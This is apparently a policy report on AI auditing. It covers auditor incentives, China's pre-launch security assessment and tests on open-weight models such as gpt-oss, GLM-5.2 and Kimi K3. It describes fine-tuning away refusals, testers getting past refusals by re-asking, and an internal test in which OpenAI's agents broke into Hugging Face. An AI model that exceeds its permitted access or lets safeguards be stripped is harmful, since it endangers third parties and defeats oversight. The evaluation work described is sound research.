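The law allows the Commission to appoint independent experts for these evaluations. In 2025 its AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including work on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission chooses and pays these contractors, whereas under the Code and in Illinois the developer chooses who evaluates it.

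### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether this matters comes from a two-year field experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013). The state required certain polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the regulator.

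The researchers worked with the regulator and divided 473 plants at random into two groups. In one group, 240 plants continued to hire auditors as before. For the other 233 plants, the researchers changed the system in several ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Technical staff visited a random sample of plants again and repeated the auditors' measurements.
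- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system produced mostly worthless reports. Auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust that plants release into the air. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings lay just below the limit.

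Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The auditors who worked in both groups reported more honestly under the new rules, so hiring more honest people does not fully explain the improvement.

The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the unreformed group. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, this would move an average plant to about the 42nd percentile of that group. The reduction came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator if it learned how much they polluted.

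The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or bonuses. Central payment alone might have achieved much less if nobody had checked the auditors' work.

### What would carry over to AI

The most important lesson is that the risk of losing the next contract puts pressure on auditors. A plant in Gujarat did not need to tie the fee to a good result, because it could hire a different auditor the following year. The Illinois ban on fees that depend on the findings would not have removed that pressure, since an auditor who criticises Tarn in 2028 can receive the full fee and still lose the work in 2029.

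Legally required audits could also use repeat checks. A second team might take a random sample of Tarn's claims, examine the same logs and compare its conclusions with the first auditor's. The Illinois law would help with such a check because it requires the company to keep an unredacted copy of the report for as long as a model is in use and for five years afterwards, but it doesn't assign anyone to do the check.

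Measurements of AI models would be much harder to repeat than those in Gujarat, where a technician could return to the same chimney and compare a number with a legal limit. Two competent AI evaluators might disagree about a model's abilities because they used different prompts, software or computing budgets, as METR's experience with time horizons shows. Bonuses for accuracy would be riskier still, because often nobody knows the correct answer. An evaluator who expected a bonus for agreeing with the second team might avoid an unusual method that could have found something new.

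Random assignment needs a large pool of auditors. Gujarat had enough qualified firms to audit hundreds of plants, whereas only a few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risk or deception. Some of them may work for a competitor or lack the security to handle a model that has no safeguards. A lottery among two or three evaluators would still stop a developer from picking the friendliest one, but a biology specialist could be assigned to investigate a hacking risk.

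Auditors can depend on developers for access as well as payment. Even if a central fund paid for audits, evaluators such as METR would still need developers' permission to test unreleased models. The Illinois law partly addresses this by giving the auditor a right of access, but a developer can still choose an auditor who is less likely to use that right fully.

The worst polluters in Gujarat cut their pollution because honest audit reports exposed them to a regulator that could punish them. In Illinois, an honest report would reach an attorney general who can seek a penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation. The European Commission has stronger powers, so an honest report might change a developer's behaviour more in Europe.

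### A common fund or regulated fees

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that leading developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels they considered, $19 billion to $100 billion per company, each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even the lower figure would probably cover the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their highest levels of audit.

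An independent non-profit would run the fund and set requirements for assessors' skills and security. Assessors would change companies after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to bring the first members together and provide the initial funding. That would be quick to arrange, but the companies could reduce their contributions if they disliked the results. A compulsory levy would be less vulnerable to this pressure, but it would need a law and an agency to collect it.

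Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen as a warning, arguing that the firm ignored signs of fraud at Enron to keep a valuable consulting client. Andersen had a long-established reputation to protect, but fear of losing it did not make the firm strict enough with Enron.

The American laws would prevent only part of this. California forbids registered auditors to assess their own earlier work and bars business relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A consulting contract as large as Andersen's would probably fail that test. The Illinois law bans a "financial interest" between auditor and client without defining the term, so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. A ban on selling consulting to audit clients would remove the doubt.

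There is still a good practical case for letting developers pay for audits. They have the money, and they cause the need for the audit. A developer can also hire a specialist immediately, while a public fund would first need staff and a way to choose among very different evaluators. Illinois and both California laws allow this arrangement, and companies in other industries have long paid for their own audits. The record of those audits is mixed, and one commenter told NTIA that market incentives probably favoured lax audits.

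Rules could reduce the pressure even before a fund is set up. Tarn might hire its auditor on a fixed three-year contract that it could not end because of a critical finding, and have to change firms when the contract expired. The state could ask a second team to recheck a few audits each year, with Tarn paying for the team but not choosing it. Once California has approved enough verification organisations, it could draw the auditor by lot from those with the right expertise. Tarn would still pay, but a critical auditor would no longer need Tarn's goodwill to get its next job.

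## China's security assessment before a service opens to the public

Most companies that want to offer a chatbot or an image generator to the public in mainland China must first complete a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. This requirement covers many more organisations than the Illinois law or the EU's Code of Practice, which apply to the developers of the most powerful models. But the company may do the assessment itself, so it is often not an outside audit.

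### Which services must file

Since 15 August 2023, China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have applied to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Companies that develop or use AI without offering it to the public are exempt. If Tarn, the imaginary developer, were Chinese, its programmers could use Tarn 4 at work for months without an assessment. The rules also would not have covered the internal test from which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

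Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define these terms, which also appear in China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms (解, 任 and 周, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, 2026). *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide for foreign companies, lists chatbots, translation tools, music generators and coding assistants among the products that may need to file. Article 17 does not state that the assessment must come before launch, but Mondaq's legal commentary *企业AI备案了吗？* treats it as a pre-launch duty.

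A company that trains its own model, or runs an unfiled open-source model on its own servers, needs a full filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. A company whose product only calls a model that someone else has filed can instead register with the local cyberspace office. Hospitals, insurers and a maker of household appliances have used this lighter route, according to Sabio's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (2026). It is unclear which route applies to companies that fine-tune a filed model, because no public rule specifies how much fine-tuning makes a full filing necessary, according to Mondaq.

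For a full filing, Tarn would test its training data and its model, write an assessment report and submit it through the local office. Once the filing was complete, Tarn would have to display the model's name and filing number in its product.

In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against misuse of AI and made unfiled services one of its first targets. In the first phase it took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, according to Mondaq, although this total includes violations other than failure to file. Penalties under the Measures range from a warning to suspension of the service.

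### Thirty-one risks and three question banks

The Measures set no test thresholds. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, supplied them in February 2024 in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), followed in November 2025 and kept the main thresholds. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted it.

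Both documents list the same 31 risks, in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
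| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The checks begin with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, the provider examines a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means that it falls under one of the first four groups, the provider may not use the source. It repeats the check after collection. If Tarn sampled 1,000 pages from a website and found such content on 60 of them, it could not use any of the site.

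The provider then filters the data and tests what remains. Under the 2025 standard, people check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98 per cent must be clean. The provider also needs licences for open-source data and consent or another legal basis for using personal information.

To test the model, the provider builds three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month:

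- at least 2,000 questions that cover all 31 risks;
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer;
- at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health.

The minimum number of questions for each risk adds up to only 1,130, so the provider can choose the subjects of the other 870 questions in the first bank.

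These numbers differ in force. In the 2024 document, the question bank sizes are recommendations that do not affect the overall result. In the 2025 standard, the 5 per cent limit for data sources and the 90 per cent pass rate for answers are in the main requirements, while the question banks and other thresholds are in an appendix "for reference".

### Whether a service passes

Suppose Tarn draws 1,000 questions at random from its bank of 2,000. Its staff grade the model's original answers, before any filter has changed them, and find that 930 contain none of the 31 risks. The required minimum is 90 per cent, or 900 answers, so Tarn passes this check. It must also pass an automated check on at least 1,000 questions and two tests of when the model refuses:

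| Check | Sample | Required | Tarn's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers graded by people | 1,000 | At least 900 clean | 930 clean | Pass |
| Answers graded by software | 1,000 | At least 900 clean | 915 clean | Pass |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 285 refusals | 288 refusals | Pass |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 15 refusals | 21 refusals | Fail |

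Tarn 4 refuses 7 per cent of the questions it should answer, which is above the 5 per cent limit. Under the 2025 standard, one failed check is enough to make the model's output "non-compliant". Tarn could train the model to refuse less often, but the model might then answer questions it should refuse. Because there are tests for both kinds of error, a provider can't pass simply by making its model avoid every sensitive subject.

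A failed check does not necessarily end the process. The 2024 document lets a provider report that it does not meet a requirement, explain why and describe how it plans to meet it. The assessment then concludes that the service "partially" meets the requirements. The document does not specify whether the authorities should accept a filing with this result.

The pass rate for answers also combines very different failures. If 50 of Tarn's 2,000 questions concerned the promotion of terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. Tarn 4 could fail all 25 and still score 97.5 per cent if it passed the rest. An average may be adequate for measuring how often a chatbot gives offensive or inaccurate answers, but it can hide a complete failure on the most important subject.

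### Who checks the provider's work

According to TC260, the provider may do the assessment itself or hire a third party, so unlike the polluting plants in Gujarat, it does not have to use an outside auditor. An in-house report needs the signatures of the company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the safety assessment and the manager responsible for its legal part. One person may sign in two of these roles. The signatures show who is responsible if the report is false, but the provider still writes the questions, grades the answers and reports the score. If its staff count 895 clean answers and it needs 900 to pass, it has an obvious reason to reconsider some of the answers they failed.

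Regulators could correct for this by testing models with their own questions, but neither the Measures nor the 2024 document describes any tests that the authorities must run before they accept a filing. The Measures do let them inspect providers, who must explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work, and must give inspectors technical help and data. Inspectors must keep commercial secrets confidential.

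The public can see which services have filed. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 applications had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Ten months earlier, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that these figures do not show how many models or companies there are.

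A public entry contains little about safety. Apple's entry, for example, shows that its Shanghai subsidiary completed a filing for Apple Intelligence on 8 July 2026 and that the service runs on Apple phones, according to etnet's *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026). The Measures do not require Apple or the regulator to publish the assessment report or the test scores, so users can find out that a service has completed the procedure but not whether it gave 901 clean answers or 999. Even with redactions, METR's reviews of Anthropic reveal much more about a single model than a public entry does.

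### What "security" means in the assessment

The Chinese word *ānquán* can mean safety or security. The 2025 standard's own English title uses "security", but its American translators chose "safety" because the text is mainly about preventing accidents rather than deliberate attacks.

The standard requires some conventional security work. Providers have to audit their software for vulnerabilities, separate the computers used for training from those that run the service, and watch for malicious inputs. They also have to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger. But most of the numerical thresholds concern prohibited content in the training data and the model's answers.

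In September 2025, the standards committee published a guide to AI incidents with similar priorities. Its examples of serious incidents include grave violations of socialist core values and large data leaks, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*.

The assessment is therefore a poor measure of how useful a model would be to an attacker. A question about making a nerve agent could fit under one of the 31 risks, such as endangering people's health. If Tarn 4 refused to answer, the refusal would count in its favour, although the model might be able to give every step. The Chinese standard has no equivalent of AISI's simulated networks, and its checks do not test whether a model could write working malware or escape from a test environment.

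### Do newer frameworks add such tests?

Chinese regulators have known about these dangers since at least 2024. The 2024 document told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use for malware and biological or chemical weapons. It set no tests for these risks, and the main requirements of the 2025 standard do not mention them.

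A separate AI safety framework, issued in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance, warned that future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. The September 2025 version added a principle of "preventing loss of control", according to NDTV's *Explained*. The government issued a third version on 14 September 2026. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) describes it as an outline of principles.

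China's rules for AI agents are becoming more specific. A May 2026 policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. China has also begun to draft a compulsory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, said would be the first of its kind. In July, Chinese authorities started work on a safety benchmark for large models, but the concerns Chen (2026) mentions in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* are data leaks and false answers.

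None of these steps is known to have added a test for hacking, biological weapons or loss of control that a service must pass before launch. The agent standard could add one, but it was still being drafted in September 2026. The Standard reports that China also has not proposed placing independent evaluators inside its AI companies.

### A uniform gate and political compliance

The Chinese system has advantages over voluntary testing. A developer cannot lawfully avoid the assessment if it offers a covered service to the public. Companies know the thresholds in advance, and the thresholds are the same for a small start-up as for Alibaba. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Routine in-house tests also allow the system to cover more than a thousand services, too many for the few specialists who can test frontier models.

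The system is less uniform in practice than on paper. Each provider writes its own questions, so two services that both score 93 per cent may have taken tests of very different difficulty. The 2025 standard calls for a new in-house assessment after an important update, but it does not define "important". The standard's American translators doubt that its stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and change their models so quickly.

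A more fundamental criticism concerns the purpose of the assessment. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) argues that the state is building political requirements into the design and operation of AI systems. The standard supports this criticism. Its first group of risks includes harming the national image, so an accurate answer about a government failure could count as unsafe. A model also fails if it refuses too many ordinary questions about Chinese politics and history, so it has to answer most of them in ways the state accepts.

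The assessment covers more than political compliance. Only eight of the 31 risks belong to the first group, and some of those, such as promoting terrorism, would concern regulators almost anywhere. The other risks include discrimination, privacy and copyright, which AI regulation in other countries also commonly covers. But a single pass mark combines all of these with political content, so users cannot tell from a filing number whether a service is safe in a sense they care about.

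A government could keep the requirement for an assessment before launch but change the tests. Adding questions about pathogens to the provider's question bank would not be enough, because a 90 per cent pass rate would still allow dangerous answers and the provider would still grade its own work. The government would also need specialist testers like AISI's. China's assessment applies to public services rather than to models as such. Developers that publish their weights or license them abroad face a separate export registration, which DeepSeek and MiniMax completed in October 2026, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

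## Open-weight models: testing before a release that cannot be recalled

A regulator can suspend a chatbot, and a company can repair or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can suspend, repair or withdraw every copy, and anyone can modify one. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out after its release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. Copies still circulate widely even though the model was withdrawn.

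An auditor learns less from testing an open-weight model as released, because the test only shows how the model behaves for people who leave it unchanged, and the worst harm would probably come from someone who modified it. The auditor also has to judge the marginal risk, which is the danger the release would add to what attackers can already do with other models. If three equally capable models can already be downloaded, a fourth gives attackers little they don't already have.

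The findings also have to hold for longer. Suppose Tarn, the imaginary developer, publishes the weights of Tarn 4 in June. An attacker could still be using them three years later, with better tools and cheaper computing power than any auditor had in May.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model, as released, did not reach the "High" level of the company's safety policy in biology and chemistry, hacking or self-improvement. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI then asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach that level, and whether the release would significantly advance the dangerous biological abilities of open models.

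*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers simulated an attack on the model. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. They published only a general account of the method and kept the modified weights private.

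They mainly compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below "High" in both areas. If the modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, it was presumably below "High" too. They also compared it with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
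|---|---|---|
| Questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | About the same as all three |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

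The biology training raised the scores, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It was weak at laboratory troubleshooting. No model that OpenAI tested on the unpublished procedures reached 36.4 per cent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

The hacking training achieved much less. The original model had never refused these exercises, so removing refusals made no difference. Most of its failures came from general faults such as poor time management and giving up too soon. No model completed any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional-level exercises. An intruder who made that many attempts on a live network would risk detection, but someone searching open-source code for flaws could make them in private.

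OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High". The results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

### Reviewing the method instead of repeating the work

Three outside parties reviewed the method: METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied how AI agents exploit software flaws. OpenAI did not ask them to repeat the fine-tuning, because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure for it. The reviewers received a draft of the paper and non-public details of the data and methods, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers.

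They made 22 recommendations and labelled 12 highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 9 of those 12 and on 2 of the other 10. It added training data on troubleshooting, created the test with unpublished procedures, and replaced an outdated virology test. It also checked with its own researchers whether the training settings drew out the model's full capabilities, and changed some of them. These changes made the attack stronger.

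OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations and gave its reasons:

- The reviewers wanted every test to let the model make several attempts and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little from doing it in all of them.
- They wanted OpenAI to stop using one troubleshooting test as a criterion for "High", because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because dropping it would have left a major gap.
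- They wanted to know how much an open model could add where a closed model refuses to answer. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the harmless questions that stood in for dangerous ones in its tests, so the calculation would reveal little about real malicious requests.

The last answer exposes a weakness in the evidence, because an attacker can use both open and closed models. He could ask a closed model for everything it will explain and gpt-oss for the rest. OpenAI later wrote that it had given reasons for the recommendations it did not adopt, but the model card explains only these three and does not describe the other eight.

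SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned model and found it less reliable and less thorough than o3 across the whole assessment, which included manual attempts to get dangerous help. But on four automated biology tests, the model did about as well as o3 on average, according to Wallace and colleagues. The finding that gpt-oss stayed clearly below o3 therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own tests.

The reviewers had to trust that OpenAI had carried out the attack as it described. After the release, anyone with enough money and skill could repeat it on the published weights, but by then a worse result could not have stopped the release.

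### A baseline that keeps moving

The answer to OpenAI's second question depended on what its competitors had released, and gpt-oss would have looked riskier a few weeks earlier. SecureBio had compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model at the time, and gpt-oss generally did better, leading by about three to five points on the automated tests. While OpenAI was still working, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out. OpenAI tested them and found them good enough that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art.

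Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with the other models and overstated the added risk of gpt-oss. But they may also have underestimated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. They acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain something by restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

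They also warn against relying on marginal risk alone. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 80 points on some test, the best open model scores 60, and developers consider an increase of four points too small to matter. After five such releases, an open model scores 80, although each developer could truthfully claim to have added little. A developer therefore also needs a limit that stays the same when competitors release stronger models, as OpenAI had with its "High" level.

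Competition makes that limit harder to keep. The documentation for DeepSeek's V3.2 model, released in December 2025, did not mention any pre-release safety tests. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim noted that DeepSeek might have done tests without publishing them, and thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. But he feared that such releases would encourage American companies to cut corners on the grounds that dangerous models were going to exist anyway, which is a harmful use of the marginal-risk argument.

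### What governments found after the release

Governments can test an open-weight model without the developer's help. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the American institute CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated three weeks after the release, notes that Z.ai had reported no test results for the model's hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking.

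CAISI measured the broad abilities of this model and of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Britain's AISI measured their hacking skills on short tasks and on The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack. The table shows which earlier closed models they resembled.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Broad abilities | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
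| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Broad abilities | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI sees this gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either of the two Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

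Outside tests also corrected a developer's claims. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as models released two months earlier. CAISI, using some non-public tests, found that it was about eight months behind.

These models' safeguards did little to prevent hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten tasks that required it to develop working attacks on software. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

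Neither institute answered the question OpenAI had asked about gpt-oss. CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with the trained refusals removed, and AISI made no special effort to bring out the models' best performance. Their results show what someone could do with little preparation, so a well-funded attacker could probably do more.

American tests of Chinese models can also serve a political purpose. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called it dangerous to rely on foreign AI, according to NIST. For DeepSeek V4, CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes it harder to select only unfavourable tests. Anyone who suspects bias can download the weights and rerun the public tests.

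### The case for publishing weights

The best argument for open publication is that anyone can study the weights and report the results without the developer's permission or redactions. Other researchers can repeat the work on the same model, because a downloaded copy does not change. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also needs direct access to the weights.

Outsiders may still not know what data an open-weight model was trained on or how it was developed, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Someone with only the weights of gpt-oss could not have found out which recommendations OpenAI rejected.

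Published weights also let a hospital or a bank run the model on its own computers without sending data to the developer. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, argues that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

Cost is a more limited argument, because the developers of the strongest open models can afford some outside testing, even if a small laboratory cannot. Even the lowest level of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose could cost too much for a university group and prevent it from releasing a model. But Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and the same audit would cost it well under one per cent of that.

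The case against publishing a model's weights depends on when a problem is discovered. Researchers might find in September, for example, that a week of extra training turns Tarn 4 into a useful guide for making a pathogen. Tarn could withdraw the model the same day if it had kept the weights private. If it had published them, it could only warn people, and attackers would also learn from the warning which model to download.

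For a model far below any dangerous threshold, this risk is small and the benefits of publication are large. The balance changes as models approach the threshold, because public scrutiny starts only after an irreversible release. Wallace and colleagues think that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may eventually reach "High". They call for methods that would prevent users from training a model for certain tasks, and for investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats.

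### Publishing the weights in a second stage

A developer can first offer a model through its own service and publish the weights later. During the first stage, the developer can watch for misuse, fix the safeguards and still decide not to publish.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in this way, opening the hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planning to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and AISI published a joint test of the model on 23 July. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, while GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 exercises in attacking browser software, whereas the strongest models did so in about 20.

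Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after a closed model first did. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They did not say whether Moonshot should publish the weights. Moonshot then published them with a technical report, according to The Decoder.

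The institutes tested Kimi K3 before the irreversible release of its weights, whereas DeepSeek V3.2 is not known to have had outside testing before its release. Their testing was incomplete because the way Moonshot hosted the model allowed them to run only some of their tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from a single set of 41 tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a wider evaluation on a copy that Irregular ran itself, including open-ended searches for flaws in real targets. Irregular found the model particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

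Moonshot used a two-stage release again for Kimi K3.1 Pro, opening the hosted service on 24 October and promising the weights by 4 November. It had also removed hacking-related material from the model's training this time. On Moonshot's own hacking test the model scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without such measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The model still scored higher than its predecessor. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that nobody outside the company could check these figures until the weights were available.

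Filtering out the material may not protect the model for long, since an attacker can train it on what is missing. OpenAI's experience also suggests caution. The company gave gpt-oss about half as much biology-related text as its closed model o4-mini, yet the two did about equally well on biology tests once neither refused to answer. Moonshot's result looks better, but it concerns hacking rather than biology, and the published scores do not show how much training would undo the reduction.

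Moonshot also stated that it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, the rule is weak, because Moonshot could still publish a model as capable as the best closed one, whose developer can at least monitor users and block some requests.

Both times, Moonshot left 11 days between opening the service and its deadline for releasing the weights, well short of the 20 business days often needed under the AEF-1 standard. More time would not be enough if testers could use only the hosted version, because they could not test what an attacker might achieve by fine-tuning the model. A developer could solve this by giving a few trusted evaluators the weights, or a secure way to fine-tune the model, while the public has only the hosted version.

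The developer would also have to decide in advance which test results would make it keep the weights private. Without such a rule, it might release the weights regardless of what the testers found, especially if it had promised customers a date. A longer first stage gives competitors more time to publish a similar model. But the developer can earn money from its hosted service in the meantime, and defenders gain time to fix the weaknesses the tests revealed.

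## Shared public repositories and how they compare with contractor-led audits

Outsiders can repeat an evaluator's work on an open-weight model only if the test is public too. Shared public repositories hold such tests, along with results and records of failures, and many people can add to them. In a contractor-led audit, the auditor works under contract to a developer or a government and usually keeps the evidence confidential.

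### Tests that anyone can run

Inspect Evals is a library of tests for Inspect, the free evaluation software that Britain's AISI released in May 2024. AISI created the library with Arcadia Impact in London and the Vector Institute in Canada. A funding appeal on Manifund, a website for charitable projects, lists the research organisation RAND, the American institute CAISI and METR among the library's users.

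*BenchMarker* (2026) explains that a test in Inspect has three parts. The task is the set of questions, the solver is the model or system that answers them, and the scorer judges the answers. One test in UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* catalogue checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie. In such a test, a tester might ask Tarn 4, the imaginary model from earlier, whether a medicine has official approval, then tell it to sell the medicine and ask again. The scorer would compare the two answers. Because the code is public, anyone can see exactly what counts as a lie and run the same test on another company's model.

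A faulty copy of a published test can give misleading scores. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the repository's maintainers run leading models on part of each copy and investigate any score that differs from the original by more than 5 per cent. Such differences are fairly common, because papers often omit settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. To save money, contributors often check only a random sample, limited to $100 or 10 to 20 per cent of the questions, so they can miss rare faults.

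By 2026 the library had more than 120 tests, too many for the maintainers to keep compatible in a single package. On 8 May they stopped accepting code and turned the library into a register. Contributors now keep a test in their own online repository and submit a short file that points to it. According to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, most quality checks no longer block a submission and instead serve as a guide to the test's reliability. Sharing a test has become easier, but users have to judge its quality for themselves. The project is still active and released a new version on 23 November, according to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026).

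AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots from the industry consortium MLCommons, keeps half its questions secret. According to MLCommons, the test has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, divided between a public set that developers can practise on and a private set for the official test. Other AI models grade the answers, and MLCommons publishes an overall grade for each system and a separate grade for each of 12 hazards.

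### Results from many sources

HELM, a Stanford project, runs many models on the same tests and publishes the results. Every Eval Ever collects results from HELM, research papers, leaderboards and other sources, and converts them to a common format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collection had more than 200,000 results by 4 May 2026, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 tests. A record can show who ran a test, with which software and settings, and whether the evaluator was the model's own developer.

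LLaMA 65B, an early model from Meta, scored 63.7 in one evaluation on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and 48.8 in another that used different software. Every Eval Ever keeps both results and records where each came from, so a reader can find out which is the fair comparison for a rival model that scored 55.

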